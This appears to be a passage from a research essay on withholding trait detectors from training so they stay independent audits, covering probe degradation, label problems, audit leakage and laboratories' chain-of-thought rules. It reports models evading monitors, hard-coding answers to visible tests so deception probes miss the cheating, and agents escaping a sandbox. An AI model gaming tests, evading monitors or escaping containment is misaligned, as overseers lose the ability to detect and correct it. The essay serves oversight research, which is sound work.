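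The measurements are also noisy. Each row comes from one training run, and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the penalty's apparent benefit is a difference of three responses. An AUROC of 0.87 measured on 11 toxic and 89 harmless responses would have a standard error of about 0.07. If the AUROC tests used samples that small, chance could explain both the gap between the held-out probes in the first two rows and the finding that refitted probes did worse than held-out ones after training with the text classifier. That finding also conflicts with the paper's summary, which states that retraining the probes consistently restores high accuracy.

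Using ten probes instead of one raised the held-out AUROC after preference training from 0.94 to 0.99, but produced no similar gain in the supervised runs. Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles add little when a developer can refit the probe.

Wehner and Fritz's experiments can't show whether holding a probe back protects a developer, because no training probe failed badly. The held-out probes differed from the training probes only in their weights and examples. A better test would start from a setup known to ruin the training detector, then check which kinds of held-out detector still work. Toxicity is also easy to see in text, and Wehner and Fritz note that they can't tell whether preference training removed toxic processing or only kept it out of the responses.

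*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) gives a clearer example of why a developer needs a separate detector. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, together with linear predictors meant to keep information about chosen words readable in its activations. With 512 words, the predictors achieved a low loss by predicting that each word was absent, which was usually true. Probes fitted independently afterwards showed that nothing had become more readable, a failure that the predictors' own loss would have hidden. When Dingeto rebalanced the loss so that this shortcut stopped working, independent probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99.

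Models trained specifically to evade detectors can also evade some that were left out of training, though in *RL-Obfuscation* (2025), Gupta and Jenner's model evaded only some of the monitors they tested.

### Refitting needs labels

If a held-out detector fails, the developer can refit it, but only if the concept is still readable and reliable labels are available. Dingeto found that when small models continued training, fixed probes fell to nearly chance within 1,500 steps. A linear map (plus a constant) from the new activations to the old ones restored their accuracy in all nine cases without any labels, much as in Duan's experiments. But Dingeto also found that training a model to move its activations toward reconstructions made from text removed information, and even new probes lost accuracy.

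Labeled responses from before training are easy to reuse, but they cover only the old forms of the trait. Taufeeque and colleagues trained models on coding tasks, with no detector in the reward, until the models hard-coded the answers to visible tests. Probes fitted to general examples of deception then failed to detect this cheating, even when they were fitted after training. Their AUROC fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. The models had also become more likely to describe hard-coding as acceptable, so they may no longer have represented it as deception. A new probe fitted to labeled examples of the cheating reached 1.00, so the information was still there, but the researchers needed to know which programs cheated to find it.

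For malice or dishonesty, the labels usually come from a judge that reads the responses. Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses, of which 100 are malicious, and the judge labels only 60 of those as malicious. The other 40 are labeled harmless in the refitting data, so the probe is trained to score them low. If the new probe catches the 60 and misses the 40, it will get a perfect score against the judge's labels. A better probe that caught all 100 would appear to raise 40 false alarms, and the developer might reject it.

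More examples labeled by the same judge won't fix this. The developer needs labels from evidence that the model could not disguise, such as hidden tests for code or records of which files a model opened. The developer could also deliberately train a model to have the trait, so that it is known when that model is acting on the trait. But the model under test may represent the trait differently, as the failure of the general deception probes suggests. Refitting is therefore most reliable for traits that a developer can already measure in other ways.

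### Reading the new model's text with the original model

A developer can run the new model's responses through the original model, where the old detector and threshold still fit, without new labels. Comparing the two models' readouts on the same response also takes no labels. A gap between them, such as the one Grant and colleagues found after preventative steering, shows that the old threshold no longer fits the new model. It doesn't show whether the new model has lost the trait, because the representation can change whether or not the trait is lost.

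A detector that reads the original model's activations can't detect anything that depends on how the response was produced. For example, two fine-tuned models might both answer "I don't know" when a user asks about a security flaw, one because it lacks the answer and the other because it is withholding it. The original model receives the same words in both cases, so the detector gives both the same score. Only the activations of the model that wrote the answer could distinguish them.

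The original model can also misread text that depends on what the new model has learned. For example, a new model fine-tuned on events after the original's training cutoff could lie about those events, and the original would have no way to recognize the claim as false. This method also doesn't help when the wording itself keeps the detector from flagging the text. In experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues, the justifications that some cheating models wrote also lowered the probe's score when the original model read them.

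### A procedure for reserving detectors

The steps below put these points in order for a developer planning to use preventative steering or a similar intervention. Steps marked "inferred" are based on other results or general reasoning, not on direct tests of trait detectors.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Before computing any vector, divide the prompts, trait instructions and labeled responses into three sets: one for the intervention, one for the held-out detectors and one for the final behavior test. | Wehner and Fritz tested separate examples for held-out probes, but no training probe failed badly. |
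| 2. Hold back detectors that differ in method or model as well as in weights. | Inferred. Fel and colleagues tested linear probes at other layers, which often failed too. |
| 3. Record each detector's AUROC, its catch rate at a fixed threshold and its joint misses with the others. Measure these on the original model and on a control fine-tuned without the intervention. | Tested for single detectors by Duan and by Fel and colleagues. Joint misses after preventative steering are untested. |
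| 4. Choose the steering strength, layer and stopping point without looking at the held-out detectors. | Inferred |
| 5. Measure the trait in new responses, using tests that did not guide the tuning. | Tested by Zhou and Tao, whose hidden tests exposed cheating behind a monitor score of zero. |
| 6. Run the held-out detectors on the finished model and compare them with the behavior test and the control. | Inferred as part of a single final audit |
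| 7. If the result leads to any change in the training, retire the detector from testing and use another one next time. | Inferred |

Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on preventative steering.

The first step is easy to get wrong with persona vectors, because all the material often comes from one set of instructions and one judge. If the held-out detector comes from the same "You are an evil assistant" prompts as the steering vector, both may represent the same exaggerated malice. The developer could instead use held-out examples from a different source, such as malicious answers written by people, and have a second judge label them.

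A retired detector can still be used to monitor the model or to choose between later versions, but it can no longer provide an independent test. Developers may also have to retire similar detectors. In the example where every activation has the form (a, a), tuning a model until one probe gives low scores has the same effect as tuning it on the other probe, even if the developer never looked at the other probe. Ten similar probes therefore provide far fewer than ten independent tests.

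Dividing the data also leaves each detector with fewer examples and so makes it less accurate. For a rare trait, a developer may have enough examples for only one good held-out detector, which is a reason to use it late and change as little as possible afterwards.

### How repeated audits leak into training

A detector can influence training even if its score never enters the loss. Suppose a developer trains a model, audits it with a held-out detector, changes the recipe when the audit fails, and tries again. Suppose also that none of the recipes removes the trait, and that the detector misses each bad model with a probability of 10 percent, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 20 models passes is

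1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

A developer who reports only the last audit could truthfully say that the model passed a test that catches 90 percent of bad models, even though a bad model was very likely to pass eventually.

Repeated attempts don't always make a pass less informative. In MacDermott's selection example, where some of the training methods work, a pass would be as informative after many failures as after none, but only if each attempt is a fresh random draw and the developer learns nothing from the failures except to try again.

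Developers use a failed audit to decide what to fix. Suppose the trait appears in ten kinds of situation and the detector can recognize it in six. After each audit, the developer adds training data to fix one of the situations the detector flagged. After six rounds the detector finds nothing, but the trait remains in the other four situations. The first audit gave useful evidence about the model, but the model was certain to pass the last one because the developer had already fixed every case the detector could recognize.

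This argument is an inference, since no published experiment seems to have measured how quickly a detector of a character trait becomes less reliable as audits reuse it. The rate probably depends on how much each audit reveals, because a single pass or fail gives a developer less to act on than a list of the highest-scoring responses.

The same concern applies to OpenAI's tests of its new monitoring. Business Today reports that OpenAI replayed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which its agents had escaped a sandbox, and that the expanded system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape. OpenAI had expanded its monitoring after that attack, so the replay was not an independent test. A new incident in September is better evidence, in which the system flagged a model in training within 15 minutes after it reached the live internet through a misconfigured network service.

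### Laboratories' rules on withheld signals

The rules laboratories have published mostly concern chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) quotes an early OpenAI recommendation not to apply strong optimization pressure to this reasoning, so that it stays useful for monitoring.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that under these guidelines, automated graders should not have access to a model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published a comparable rule for detectors that read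 activations.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both failed to keep reasoning away from graders. The AI safety organization Redwood Research describes several of Anthropic's errors in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. One error exposed about 8 percent of the chains of thought to the reward function and affected three models before Anthropic noticed it. OpenAI found its cases only after building a system to scan past training runs. A grader with access to GPT-5.4 Thinking's reasoning scored 1.5 percent of that model's training attempts.

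OpenAI concluded that this had probably done little harm, because access to the reasoning had no measurable effect on the grader's scores and a general measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, but explains how both checks could miss real damage. Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1 percent of the attempts that the grader sees, and the grader lowers the reward only for those. This would affect about 15 in every million attempts overall, too few to change either measure. But frontier training is so large that the model might still learn to stop mentioning the desire. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3 percent chance that the models had learned to suppress something of this kind.

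A developer who kept a persona vector out of training would face the same risk, and leaks would be harder to trace. Training logs show when a grader prompt contains the model's reasoning, but there may be no record that someone lowered the steering strength after looking at a plot of evil-vector readouts. The developer would therefore have to log who consulted each held-out detector and what changed afterwards.

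Keeping a signal out of training doesn't guarantee that it stays useful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's ability to control what its reasoning contains. Redwood Research adds that rewarding only a model's outputs can change its reasoning too. Ordinary fine-tuning similarly weakens probes on activations, so a laboratory has to continue testing the detectors it withholds from training. OpenAI tests monitorability during training and before deployment, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The result of each test during training could influence the rest of the run, so the final assessment would need at least one measure that nobody had consulted earlier.
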